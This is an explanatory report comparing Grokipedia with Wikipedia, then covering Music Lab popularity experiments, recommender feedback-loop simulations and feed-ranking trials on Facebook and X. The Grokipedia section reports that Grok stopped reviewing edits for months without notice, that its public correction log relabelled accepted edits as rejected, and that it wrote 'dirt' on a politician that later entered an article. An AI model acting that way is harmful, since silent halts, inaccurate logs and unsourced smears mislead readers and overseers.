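Musk has called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda". Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out* reprinted a post in which he promised that Grokipedia would be a "massive improvement" and called it a necessary step towards xAI's goal of understanding the universe.

The case has some merit. Wikipedia's volunteers are not representative of humanity, and *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that Wikipedia's articles tend to associate right-of-centre public figures with somewhat more negative sentiment. A language model can also read far more than a volunteer can. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), Bill Adair, the journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, harshly criticised Grokipedia's errors but also credited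 it with finding obscure facts that Wikipedia's editors could learn from.

Some people also prefer to ask software for corrections rather than strangers. The video maker Nuseir Yassin found that Grok had written a 10,000-word article about him, which he judged 95 percent accurate. One error was a divorce, although he had never married. According to IBTimes UK's *Can Elon Musk's Grokipedia Beat Wikipedia?*, he was pleased that he did not have to beg "an anonymous editor" to correct it.

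### How Grok corrects its own articles

Musk said the team had told Grok to take Wikipedia's top million articles and change them. It kept some close to the originals and rewrote others. A Grokipedia reader who finds a mistake can highlight the passage and submit a correction through a form. Grok then approves or rejects the correction, and approved changes are supposed to appear in the article. DiResta and Robertson (2026), using data gathered by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, reported in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that half of all suggestions in the first few months got a decision within about three minutes.

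By February 2026, Grok was also making more than three-quarters of the suggestions, according to CJR. It accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70 percent of those from people. But when the same model proposes and judges a change, one gap in its knowledge can affect both steps. On 31 January, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk, although the batch released a day earlier had mentioned him several times.

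The public log of corrections was also unreliable. xAI appears to have rewritten the whole encyclopedia on 14 March. The log tied each suggestion to a highlighted passage, and where the rewrite had removed the passage, the software relabelled accepted suggestions as rejected. The log had shown ten approved changes to the article on the actress Prunella Scales, but later showed nine of them as rejected, although the article seemed to include them.

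Grokipedia's corrections then stopped for about five months. DiResta and Robertson examined 225,496 suggested edits on 34,519 pages and found no decisions after late April 2026. People kept submitting about 216 suggestions a week, and by August 13,002 were waiting. The article on SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, still did not mention that the company had sold shares to the public in June. To check whether Grok was making changes without logging them, DiResta and Robertson compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after the stoppage, and none had changed. Spam does not explain the halt, since 97 percent of the suggestions were factual updates and Grok had been approving about three-quarters of those. xAI had not announced the halt. Updates resumed in September.

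When ClueBot NG went offline, Wikipedia's other reviewers did its work, but more slowly. Only Grok could change Grokipedia's articles, so when it stopped, even the most prolific human contributor, who had submitted over 8,000 corrections, had to wait.

In some ways xAI has more control over Grokipedia than anyone has over Wikipedia, because it can change millions of articles at once. The politicians' articles that Vlahos and colleagues examined averaged about 15,500 words in the first version and 6,500 in the second. No Wikipedia committee could order such a cut. But xAI can introduce a mistake just as widely, and outsiders cannot see the instructions that produced it, so they have to infer what changed from the articles.

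### What Grokipedia copies and cites

*What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared 883,858 Grokipedia articles, nearly the entire site at launch, with their English Wikipedia counterparts. About 56 percent of the Grokipedia articles carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, but the two carried out the study independently of it.

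They split the articles into short passages and used a language model to score how similar the passages were in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. The average was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for those without. These scores are not the share of words Grok copied, since two independent articles about the same power station would also resemble each other. The article on India's Mejia Thermal Power Station is clearer evidence of copying. It had no notice, but it repeated Wikipedia's opening sentences along with a grammatical error, "Commissioned on 1996".

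The sources differed more. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of ratings for 880 sites whose reliability they have often debated, and Triedman and Mantzarlis applied it to both encyclopedias:

| Rating by Wikipedia's editors | Share of Wikipedia's citations | Share of Grokipedia's citations |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

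The comparison favours Wikipedia because its editors use this list when they choose sources. But a separate set of reliability ratings gave a similar result. Sites that scored at least 0.6 out of 1 made up 27.4 percent of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3 percent of Grokipedia's. Neither the list nor the ratings cover most of the sites that the two encyclopedias cite. Grokipedia's articles were also much longer and cited about twice as many sources, so each article had more chances to include a bad one. About 5.5 percent of Grokipedia's articles cited a blacklisted site, compared with 0.6 percent of Wikipedia's. Among 2,056 articles on controversial topics, the share on Grokipedia was 21.7 percent.

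Evidence on academic sources is mixed. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic sites among the 100 sites Grokipedia cites most, and 2 among Wikipedia's top 100. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) reports the opposite pattern in 1,000 heavily edited articles: Grokipedia had a lower share of academic and news sources and fewer citations per 1,000 words. A repeat in September 2026 on 200 articles about core topics gave the same result. Both findings could be true, because Wikipedia's editors have had the most time to improve the sources of important and heavily edited articles, while the ranking of most-cited sites covers all articles.

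Grokipedia also cited 1,050 conversations between Grok and users of X, Musk's social network. In one, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. Grok did so and labeled some of the results speculative, and a claim from its answer appeared near the start of Verhofstadt's article. A person can thus prompt Grok to write something that it later cites as a source.

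It is harder to say how often Grokipedia is wrong. Subjects have reported errors in their own articles, as Yassin did. Adair found two articles about himself, one of which had merged his career with that of a baseball coach of the same name. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, found a claim that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, she calls the claim a fabrication and traces it to an unreliable commentator. These cases show that serious errors get through, but not how often, because people whose articles are accurate have less reason to write about them. To estimate an error rate, fact-checkers would have to review a random sample of articles from both encyclopedias without knowing which encyclopedia each article came from.

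### Does Grokipedia lean to the right?

*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) compared the tone the two encyclopedias use to describe people and organizations in US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. It found only small differences for more than 75 percent of them. Most of the notable exceptions were in US politics.

Vlahos and colleagues asked four language models to rate articles on 1,394 government members from around the world, using a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's own. The models rated 39 percent of the Grokipedia articles and 29.7 percent of the Wikipedia articles as biased, usually in the politician's favour. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to social liberals, whom Wikipedia favoured. The share of articles rated neutral depended heavily on the model. Claude rated 25 percent as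 neutral, and DeepSeek 86.9 percent. The 39 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of how biased Grokipedia is in absolute terms. The comparison between the two encyclopedias is more informative, because all four models rated Grokipedia as more biased, including Grok, which showed the smallest gap. When the researchers removed the definition of neutrality from the instructions for 100 pairs of articles, about 94 percent of the ratings kept the same direction.

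Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, reached a different conclusion about American politicians. They used software that estimates whether the author of a sentence supports conservatives or liberals. In their February 2026 sample of 1,162 politicians, Grokipedia's article sounded more conservative than Wikipedia's for 89 percent of Republicans but only 53 percent of Democrats. For example, Wikipedia reports neutrally that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed an abortion ban. Grokipedia introduces the same fact with "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the software rates that sentence as almost certainly written by a conservative.

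That looks like a bias towards Republicans until one considers how conservative each politician is. For 1,022 members of Congress, past and present, they used a standard score based on roll-call votes, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. In November, the difference between the two encyclopedias followed this line:

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × conservatism score

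The shift is 0.18 to the right for a Republican with a score of 0.5 and about 0.05 to the left for a Democrat at −0.5. It is zero at a score of about −0.3, so moderate Democrats move slightly right, strong liberals move left, and the Democratic average barely changes. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may be writing about each politician as that politician's supporters would.

This is hard to reconcile with the finding that Grokipedia is harsher on social liberals. The samples and questions differ, however, since an article can sound left-wing and still be unfriendly to its subject. The software Koch and Posztos used also cannot reliably distinguish taking a side from describing someone's position, and a longer account of a senator's views may sound more partisan just because it is longer. But the pattern held among the third of articles closest in length to Wikipedia's.

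They also looked for signs that Grokipedia favoured Musk's allies. The 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 showed no detectable extra shift compared with 31 Republicans in similarly contested races. With so few politicians, the test could rule out only a fairly large effect. It also cannot show what Musk could do if he wanted to. Ryan McGrady, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told CJR that Grokipedia is "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project".

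Grokipedia's influence so far is modest. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that it had 6.7 million visits in June 2026. In March, the search-analysis company Ahrefs found about 356,000 citations of it in AI systems' answers, compared with roughly 25 million for Wikipedia.

### Wikipedia's rules on AI text, and its missing visitors

Wikipedia's community uses software to find and remove bad text but does not want it to write articles. In August 2025, editors of the English edition agreed that administrators could delete a page immediately if its author had clearly pasted in a chatbot's output without checking it. Signs of this include references to works that do not exist and sentences addressed to the chatbot's user. A year later, DiResta and Robertson wrote that Wikipedia "blocks AI submissions". The community has also told editors not to use Grokipedia as a source, partly because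 so much of it comes from Wikipedia.

Volunteers have to enforce these rules by recognizing machine-written text, and they will miss some of it. Checking an article that a chatbot wrote in seconds can take a person an hour, so the rule on immediate deletion mainly saves reviewers' time. Wikipedia also loses some good articles under this rule. That may be a serious loss for the smallest editions, although they also have the fewest people able to spot mistakes in fluent text.

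Wikipedia may be losing the readers from whom it recruits reviewers. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views had fallen by about 8 percent from the same months of 2024. According to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*, a surge of visits from Brazil in May turned out to be bots disguised as people, and the Foundation saw the decline only after it improved its bot detection and recounted. Bots and other automated visitors produced more than 88 billion views in 2025, according to Pew Research Center, so even a small error in separating them from human views could noticeably change the human total.

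The Foundation attributes the decline to people getting Wikipedia's information from chatbots and from search engines that summarize it. According to an analysis in The Signpost (2026), AI summaries are probably not the main cause, and a deeper change between generations may be. The analysis cites Similarweb's estimate that monthly visits fell by 23 percent between 2022 and 2025. A steady loss of a little over 8 percent a year would produce that fall, and if the decline was steady, some of it came before Google began showing AI summaries widely in 2024. However, the two figures measure different things, and a rough three-year total cannot show when the fall began.

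404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reported the Foundation's warning that with fewer visits, "fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content". A fall in readers does not prove a fall in editors, and the people who keep watchlists are probably the last to leave. But someone who gets a false date from a chatbot may not know which Wikipedia article it came from, and so can't correct it as easily as someone reading the article itself.

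## Music charts and shop recommendations: whether early popularity persists

Wikipedia has only one history, so nobody can check whether different early editors would have produced a different encyclopedia. Three researchers at Columbia University avoided this problem for pop songs by running several copies of the same small market at once. They wanted to know how much of a hit's success comes from the music and how much from cumulative advantage, in which items become more popular because they are already popular.

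Salganik, Dodds and Watts reported the results of an experiment on their website, Music Lab, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). The site offered 48 songs by little-known bands. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part, most of them from a website popular with American teenagers and young adults. Participants chose a song from a menu, listened to it and rated it from one to five stars. They could then download it for free.

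The software put a fifth of the visitors into an independent group that saw only the band and song names. It divided the rest at random among eight "worlds", whose members also saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. The counts started at zero. The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group. The first time, every visitor saw the songs on a grid in random order. The second time, people in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, as in a music chart.

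### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

The independent group's downloads show how appealing each song was when listeners couldn't see what others had downloaded. In all eight worlds of each experiment, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than in that group.

The hits also differed from world to world. The researchers measured this by comparing a song's share of downloads in every pair of worlds and averaging the gaps. If a song had 6 percent of downloads in one world, 2 percent in another and 1 percent in a third (invented figures), the gaps would be 4, 5 and 1 percentage points, or 3.3 on average. Some gaps would appear even without any influence, because a typical song got only about 17 downloads per world in the first experiment. To measure these chance gaps, Salganik and colleagues randomly split the independent group in half 1,000 times and compared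 the halves. The gaps between worlds were larger than the gaps between halves.

The most appealing songs never did very badly and the least appealing never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The most appealing songs had the least predictable market share, because such a song might do fairly well in one world and become a huge hit in another. Songs of middling appeal varied most in rank.

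Sorting the songs by popularity made success more unequal and harder to predict. This comparison is a little weaker than the one between the worlds and the independent group, because the two experiments recruited different people and used different menu layouts. Women and girls made up 36 percent of participants in the first experiment and 74 percent in the second. Salganik and colleagues doubted that the difference in recruitment mattered much.

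The download counts seem to have affected what people tried more than what they liked. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data as two decisions, first to sample a song and then to download it, and found that social influence mattered only for the first. This fits the overall totals in the first experiment, where 30 percent of listens led to a download among people who saw the counts and 29 percent among those who did not. In the second, the figures were 40 and 39 percent. A good song at the bottom of the chart could therefore recover if enough people scrolled down to it.

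### Turning the chart upside down

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether a false lead could sustain itself. In an experiment with 12,207 people, they let a popularity ranking of songs form and then inverted it for some later visitors, so that the least popular song appeared most popular and vice versa.

For most songs the false ranking became partly true, since songs with inflated counts attracted more downloads than they otherwise would have. But the very best songs recovered their popularity in the long run. People who saw the inverted chart also downloaded fewer songs overall, which gives a company that sells music a reason to correct a bad ranking even if it does not know which songs are in the wrong place.

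### The Pólya urn

The Pólya urn, a game named after the mathematician George Pólya, shows how luck can produce a lasting lead. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. A player repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it to the urn along with a new ball of the same colour. The red balls can stand for downloads of one song and the blue balls for downloads of another.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of red on the second draw is 2/3. The chance of two reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blues are just as likely, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After three draws, the number of reds drawn is equally likely to be zero, one, two or three. The pattern continues, so when the urn holds 100 balls, it is as likely to contain 5 red ones as 50.

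The final share of red is therefore completely random at the start, but the share soon settles down. If 70 of 100 balls are red, another red ball would raise the share to 70.3 percent and another blue ball would lower it to 69.3 percent. Red is more likely, by exactly enough to keep the expected share at 70 percent. New balls also move the share less as the urn fills. From 70 red balls in 100, the long-run share will be between about 61 and 78 percent in 19 cases out of 20. From 7,000 in 10,000, it will almost certainly be between 69 and 71 percent. If the player started again, the share would settle just as firmly at a different value.

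In this version people follow the crowd in exact proportion to its size. A stronger pull towards the leader changes the outcome. With *R* red balls and *B* blue ones, let the chance of drawing red be:

Rᵍ / (Rᵍ + Bᵍ)

When *g* is 1, this is the ordinary urn. The table shows what happens when *g* is 2.

| Red balls | Blue balls | Chance of red, ordinary urn | Chance of red, stronger pull (g = 2) |
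|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 80% |
| 3 | 1 | 75% | 90% |
| 9 | 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 60 | 40 | 60% | 69% |

With the stronger pull, there is a 54 percent chance that the first colour drawn will come up on every later draw. In the ordinary urn, the other colour is certain to come up again eventually. For any *g* above 1, one colour eventually comes up on every remaining draw, so its share approaches 100 percent. This is the kind of lock-in that Arthur described for competing technologies. For any *g* below 1, the shares move back towards equality.

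Music Lab looks more like the ordinary urn. The worlds reached different results, but in each one many songs kept some share of the downloads. Inequality and unpredictability were also fairly stable by the time the last visitors arrived, and Salganik and colleagues concluded that more people would probably not have changed the results much. If the pull of popularity had been much stronger than proportional, inequality should have kept rising as one song took a growing share of the downloads. But a pull slightly above proportional would work slowly, so an experiment with 700 people per world could not rule it out.

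The ordinary urn also leaves out quality. If someone swapped the colours of all its balls, the new shares would tend to persist, whereas the best songs in the 2008 experiment recovered. Krumme and colleagues' two decisions, whether to sample a song and whether to download it, suggest how to add quality. Suppose people sample two songs in proportion to their past downloads, but are 25 percent more likely to download the better one after sampling it. The better song will always win eventually, but it may take a very long time. Once the counts are large, the ratio of the worse song's downloads to the better song's halves only when the better song's downloads grow 32-fold, for example from 1,000 to 32,000.

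*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* examines how a better option can overtake a more popular one even while people follow the crowd. How quickly this happens depends on how many people ignore the crowd. A few visitors who sample songs at random help a good but unpopular song far more than its download count does. But a correction to the chart is of little use to the band if it comes only after most listeners have moved on to other music.

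### Recommenders that learn from the sales they prompted

Unlike a chart, which shows everyone the same list, a shop's recommender gives each customer a different one, so it could in principle help less popular products as well as popular ones. But like a feed ranker, it is part of a feedback loop, because it learns from purchases that its own lists encouraged.

If a shopper buys coffee because it is at the top of her recommendations, a model retrained on her purchases treats this one as evidence that she likes coffee. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) calls this "algorithmic confounding". It reports an early simulation in which training on such data made users' behaviour more alike without making the users better off. The users and their tastes were artificial, so the result shows that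 retraining can have this effect, but not how large the effect is in a real shop.

Later simulations started from real purchases. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, used the Amazon purchase histories of 2,191 people who volunteered their data. The simulation began after six months of real purchases and covered the next two years, with the recommender retrained every month. Each day, the simulated shoppers bought as many items as the real ones had. For each purchase, a shopper either picked from a list of 20 recommendations or chose independently. The researchers varied the share of purchases that came from the list, called the adoption rate, from zero to 100 percent.

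In a comparison of seven recommenders, individual diversity increased as the adoption rate rose, but collective diversity fell for most of them. LightGCN had the strongest effect. At full adoption, it recommended only the 20 most popular items, and shoppers' purchase histories became about twice as similar as they were without recommendations.

NeuMF, the most accurate of the seven recommenders, largely avoided this trade-off. It increased individual diversity the most, left collective diversity roughly unchanged, and made shoppers less alike. A company that chose the most accurate recommender would also have avoided most of the concentration in this case, but that may not be true elsewhere.

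In the simulation, "individual diversity" measures only how evenly a person's purchases are spread over the items they have bought. It uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for a perfectly even spread and approaches 1 for a very uneven one. Someone who buys coffee eight times and tea twice scores 0.3, while someone who buys each five times scores 0, which counts as more diverse. Someone who buys only coffee also scores 0, because there is only one item to compare. Barlacchi and colleagues themselves note that much of the apparent increase in diversity came from repeated purchases of a few popular items.

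### How the 2026 simulation changes the picture

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, added listening records from Last.fm, a music site, and followed each simulation month by month. They again found that individual consumption at the end of the two years was more even when adoption was higher, clearly for music and only mildly for Amazon. But at every adoption rate, each person's consumption became less even over time, so they call the earlier increase in individual diversity "illusory".

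That goes too far, because the two findings answer different questions. These invented Gini coefficients show how both can be true:

| | First month | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody follows recommendations | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Everybody follows recommendations | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Everyone's consumption becomes less even over time, but at both dates it is more even among people who follow recommendations than among those who don't. Only the comparison between the two groups shows what the recommendations changed.

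The 2026 simulation also included runs in which users adopted no recommendations. Consumption became less even in those runs too, so recommendations can't be the whole explanation. One likely cause is the simulated users' own habits, because 40 percent of the options they considered when choosing for themselves were things they had already consumed often. Longer records could be another cause, since a person's first ten purchases may all be different, but after two years some products will have become regular purchases. The simulation is good evidence that an overseer should not compare users only at the end of a trial, but weak evidence that the feedback loop narrows each person's tastes.

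The collective results are clearer for shopping than for music. In the Amazon data, a recommender called SpectralCF raised the Gini coefficient of the whole population's purchases from 0.71 without recommendations to 0.95 at full adoption. The coefficient would have been about 0.99 if people had bought only 20 of the 1,448 items, in equal amounts. Coffee, the most popular item, sold 36 percent more when shoppers took 80 percent of their purchases from the recommendations than when they took 20 percent, while sales of electrical outlets fell by 86 percent.

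Concentration changed much less in the music data. The most popular artists gained almost no new listeners, and their extra plays came mainly from people who already listened to them. ItemKNN, one of the older recommenders, brought new listeners to obscure artists. In both datasets, concentration rose more slowly over time and seemed to be levelling off. This is closer to the ordinary urn model than to endless growth by the leader, although SpectralCF on the Amazon data levelled off when little variety remained.

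### Evidence from real shops and streaming services

Experiments on real customers do not all agree with the simulations. Lee and Hosanagar's *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* reports a randomised trial at an online retailer. According to the 2025 simulation study by Barlacchi and colleagues, this trial did find the same pattern as most of the study's simulated recommenders. Collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar customers bought, broadened individual shoppers' purchases but reduced the overall diversity of sales.

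*Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms* (Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani, 2023) describes a field experiment on Spotify by Holtz and colleagues (2020), in which podcast recommendations increased the number of podcasts that people streamed. Each listener's choices became less diverse, while the choices of all listeners together became more diverse. This can happen if one person starts listening mostly to cycling podcasts and another mostly to podcasts about Roman history, so that the two have less in common than before.

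Both trials compared randomly chosen groups, so their results probably differ more because of the products and the recommenders than because of any flaw in the method. A recommender trained mainly on what many people buy together tends to recommend popular products, while one that closely follows a person's interests may lead them into a niche. The trials also used different services and measures of diversity, which makes it hard to say how much each factor contributed.

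Observational studies are less reliable here, because people who follow recommendations may differ from those who don't, but they help to interpret the 2026 simulation. In one of the studies reviewed by Pappalardo and colleagues, users of the film site MovieLens watched a less diverse range of films over time, but the range narrowed less for those who followed its recommendations than for those who ignored them. Looking only at the followers would have suggested that the recommender caused the narrowing, even though it was greater among users who ignored the recommendations. On Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, users who followed recommendations instead saw a less diverse range of products than other users, and the gap grew.

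Recommendations may affect people's judgement as well as their attention. In a field experiment on a film site, Aridor and colleagues (2024) found that recommendations affected how good people thought the films were. There was little sign that Music Lab's download counts did this, perhaps because anonymous totals give a listener less information than a suggestion that is supposed to match her own taste.

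### Competition between established and new suppliers

Whether a platform recommends a product can determine whether customers find it at all. Fletcher and colleagues point out that recommenders can make competition fairer by helping customers find suitable products in a huge catalogue. But they argue that several biases can harm competition even when a platform tries to recommend what each customer wants.

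Recommenders can be biased towards popular products and towards products that have been on sale for longer. A new product left off the recommender's lists stays unproven, like the untried rival in Cowan's model, while an established product of the same quality gains more data with every sale. The maker of the new product can pay for advertising or sell at a loss to get the first few thousand sales, but its established rival may not have to pay this extra cost again.

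Fletcher and colleagues expect these biases to increase concentration, make it harder for firms to enter or expand, and weaken the incentive to innovate. Prices may also rise, because a firm that keeps its place on the list after a small price increase has less reason to hold its price down. If the recommender shows two rival products to separate groups of customers, the firms may hardly compete. Fletcher and colleagues base these conclusions on economic reasoning, not measurements of real markets, but they cite two simulations that support part of the argument. Calvano and colleagues (2023) and Castellini and colleagues (2023) both found that recommenders tended to increase concentration, and Castellini and colleagues also found higher barriers to entry.

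In the Amazon simulations, niche items sold more under NeuMF than before, but almost entirely to people who had already bought them. This matters to small sellers, whose sales figures can look healthy while they reach hardly any new customers. However, the "items" in these simulations are categories such as coffee or vitamins, not individual products. A concentration of purchases on vitamins does not show that one brand is driving out another, so the simulations provide little evidence about competition between firms that sell the same thing.

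Platforms may also have reasons to favour certain suppliers, such as owning them or earning more from their products. An investigator who found a small seller far down the list would need to distinguish deliberate favouritism from the effect of missing data. Making the recommender show new products to a random sample of customers could correct the effect of missing data, but would do little to stop deliberate favouritism.

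### What simulated shoppers cannot do

People in the simulations do not get bored with the recommendations, search on another site or hear about a product from a friend. Their adoption rate stays the same however poor the lists become. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge that the 2025 simulation also leaves out price sensitivity, brand loyalty and the desire for novelty. A shopper who tired of the same coffee after six months would weaken the loop, while one loyal to a brand would slow any shift towards another.

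The simulations copy the number of purchases from real records, so simulated customers cannot respond to bad recommendations by buying less. Real listeners did respond this way when Salganik and Watts inverted the chart. This suggests that the simulations exaggerate how far a poor ranking can go before the company notices.

But life outside the platform could also make popularity more self-reinforcing, because friends often recommend hits, and newspapers and advertisers give them more attention. Visitors to Music Lab could take part only once and could not share opinions on the site, and Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets. Leaving out this outside behaviour could therefore bias the results in either direction.

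The simulations also don't show whether purchases would stay concentrated without the recommender. Barlacchi and colleagues don't turn it off halfway through either of their simulations to see whether purchases spread out again. Such a test would be easy to run, but its result would depend heavily on the assumptions about how shoppers form habits. A real shop could get better evidence by turning recommendations off for a random group of customers and tracking what they buy for several months.

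## Feeds on X, Facebook and Instagram: what happens when ranking is switched on or off

In a large 2020 trial on Facebook and Instagram, researchers replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones and detected no change in their political attitudes. A 2023 experiment on X found the same for people who switched the ranked feed off, but people who switched it on became more conservative on several issues. One possible explanation is hysteresis, in which the effects of a ranked feed persist after it is switched off.

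### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

Before the 2020 US election, Meta and a team of outside academics designed experiments on Meta's users. The company could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) reports that Michael Wagner, a professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that made the academics less independent.

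In one experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues recruited adult Americans through invitations at the top of their feeds. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a random group of participants saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept the ranked feed. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about 0.03 standard deviations in affective polarization (hostility towards the opposing party). Such a change would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st.

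The content of people's Facebook feeds changed much more:

| Type of content | Share of ranked feed | Change in chronological feed | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 15.6% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 4.4% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.8% |

On Instagram, political and untrustworthy content rose by less, and uncivil content did not fall. People also spent less time on the platforms when the feed was chronological. Participants with the ranked feed spent 73 percent more time each day than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more, or about a fifth less than the ranked group.

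Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarization, disagreement over issues or political knowledge. Two companion experiments on Facebook had similar results. Removing reshared posts cut the proportion of political news by more than half and left participants knowing less about the news, but no less polarized. Showing people about a third less content from politically like-minded sources had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes.

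Stroud and Tucker, the academics who led the project, did not know why attitudes stayed the same. In UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023), they suggested that the experiments may have been too short, that people have other sources of information, or that the platforms had already been around for a long time. Participants' friends also kept their ranked feeds, so ranking still influenced which posts those friends saw and shared.

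### The ranking that changed during the experiment

The ranked feed in the 2020 experiment differed from Facebook's usual one. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking during the study. Meta intended these "break-glass" changes to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues had not reported them.

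Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Facebook data to compare views of news from trustworthy and untrustworthy outlets. The share of views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24 percent lower for roughly four months after election day, which overlapped with the second half of the experiment. They concluded that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds.

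Untrustworthy sources supplied 2.6 percent of the ranked feed, 41 percent less than the 4.4 percent in the chronological feed. The emergency changes may account for part of that difference. If they had lowered the ranked figure by 24 percent throughout the experiment, the usual ranked feed would have contained about 3.4 percent, only 22 percent less than the chronological one. This correction is probably too large, because the experiment began almost six weeks before the election. The calculation is also rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently.

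Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about what it was doing during the study. An editor at *Science*, which had published the paper, said the paper did not need a correction but that the journal cared how people cited it with another election approaching, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Guess and colleagues had written that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

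The criticism weakens the finding about untrustworthy content more than the finding about attitudes. The emergency changes probably widened the difference in untrustworthy content between the two feeds, and attitudes still did not change. But the experiment cannot show how Facebook's ordinary ranking compares with a chronological feed. Guess and colleagues registered their plans in advance to avoid suspicion that they had changed the analysis to suit the results, but platforms do not register changes to their ranking. Bagchi and colleagues noted that the public still did not know the exact timing or effects of most of the 63 changes.

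### Switching in both directions on X

In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and a ranked "For you" feed, which also added posts from other accounts. This allowed Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) to run the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without X's help, by paying people to use one feed or the other. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned each to a feed for about seven weeks that summer. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

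Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants had used the default ranked feed and 24 percent had used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced four groups. The table shows the results at the end of the experiment, in percent, before any statistical adjustment.

| | Chronological throughout | Switched to ranked | Ranked throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
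| Prioritized issues important to Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Had a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one differed on all four measures from those who stayed with the chronological feed. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one hardly differed from those who kept the ranked feed.

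Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index. Switching ranking on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), equivalent to moving a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Most of the change seemed to come from Republicans and Independents, although the sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

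Switching ranking off moved the index by only 0.02, also in a conservative direction. The reported *p*-value implies a 95 percent interval from about −0.03 to 0.06. If leaving the ranked feed had simply undone the effect of joining it, the result should have been close to −0.12, which is outside this interval, so a lack of data does not explain the difference between switching ranking on and switching it off.

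Neither turning ranking on nor turning it off detectably changed affective polarization or which party people identified with. The ranked feed therefore seems to have influenced people's views on particular issues but not their party loyalties.

### Follows that remained

Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, and Gauthier and colleagues used a language model to label the posts. News organizations supplied about 27 percent of the chronological feed but 11 percent of the ranked one. The ranked feed had a larger share of posts from political activists (27.3 percent, compared with 21.5 percent) and of conservative posts (17.1 percent, compared with 14.6 percent). Liberal posts were still almost twice as common as conservative ones in the ranked feed, which is not surprising because the sample had more than twice as many Democrats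 as Republicans.

A difference of a few percentage points may still matter, because the ranked feed also introduced people to accounts they could follow. Those who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially activists, and no more likely to follow liberal ones. Those who left it showed no detectable change in whom they followed.

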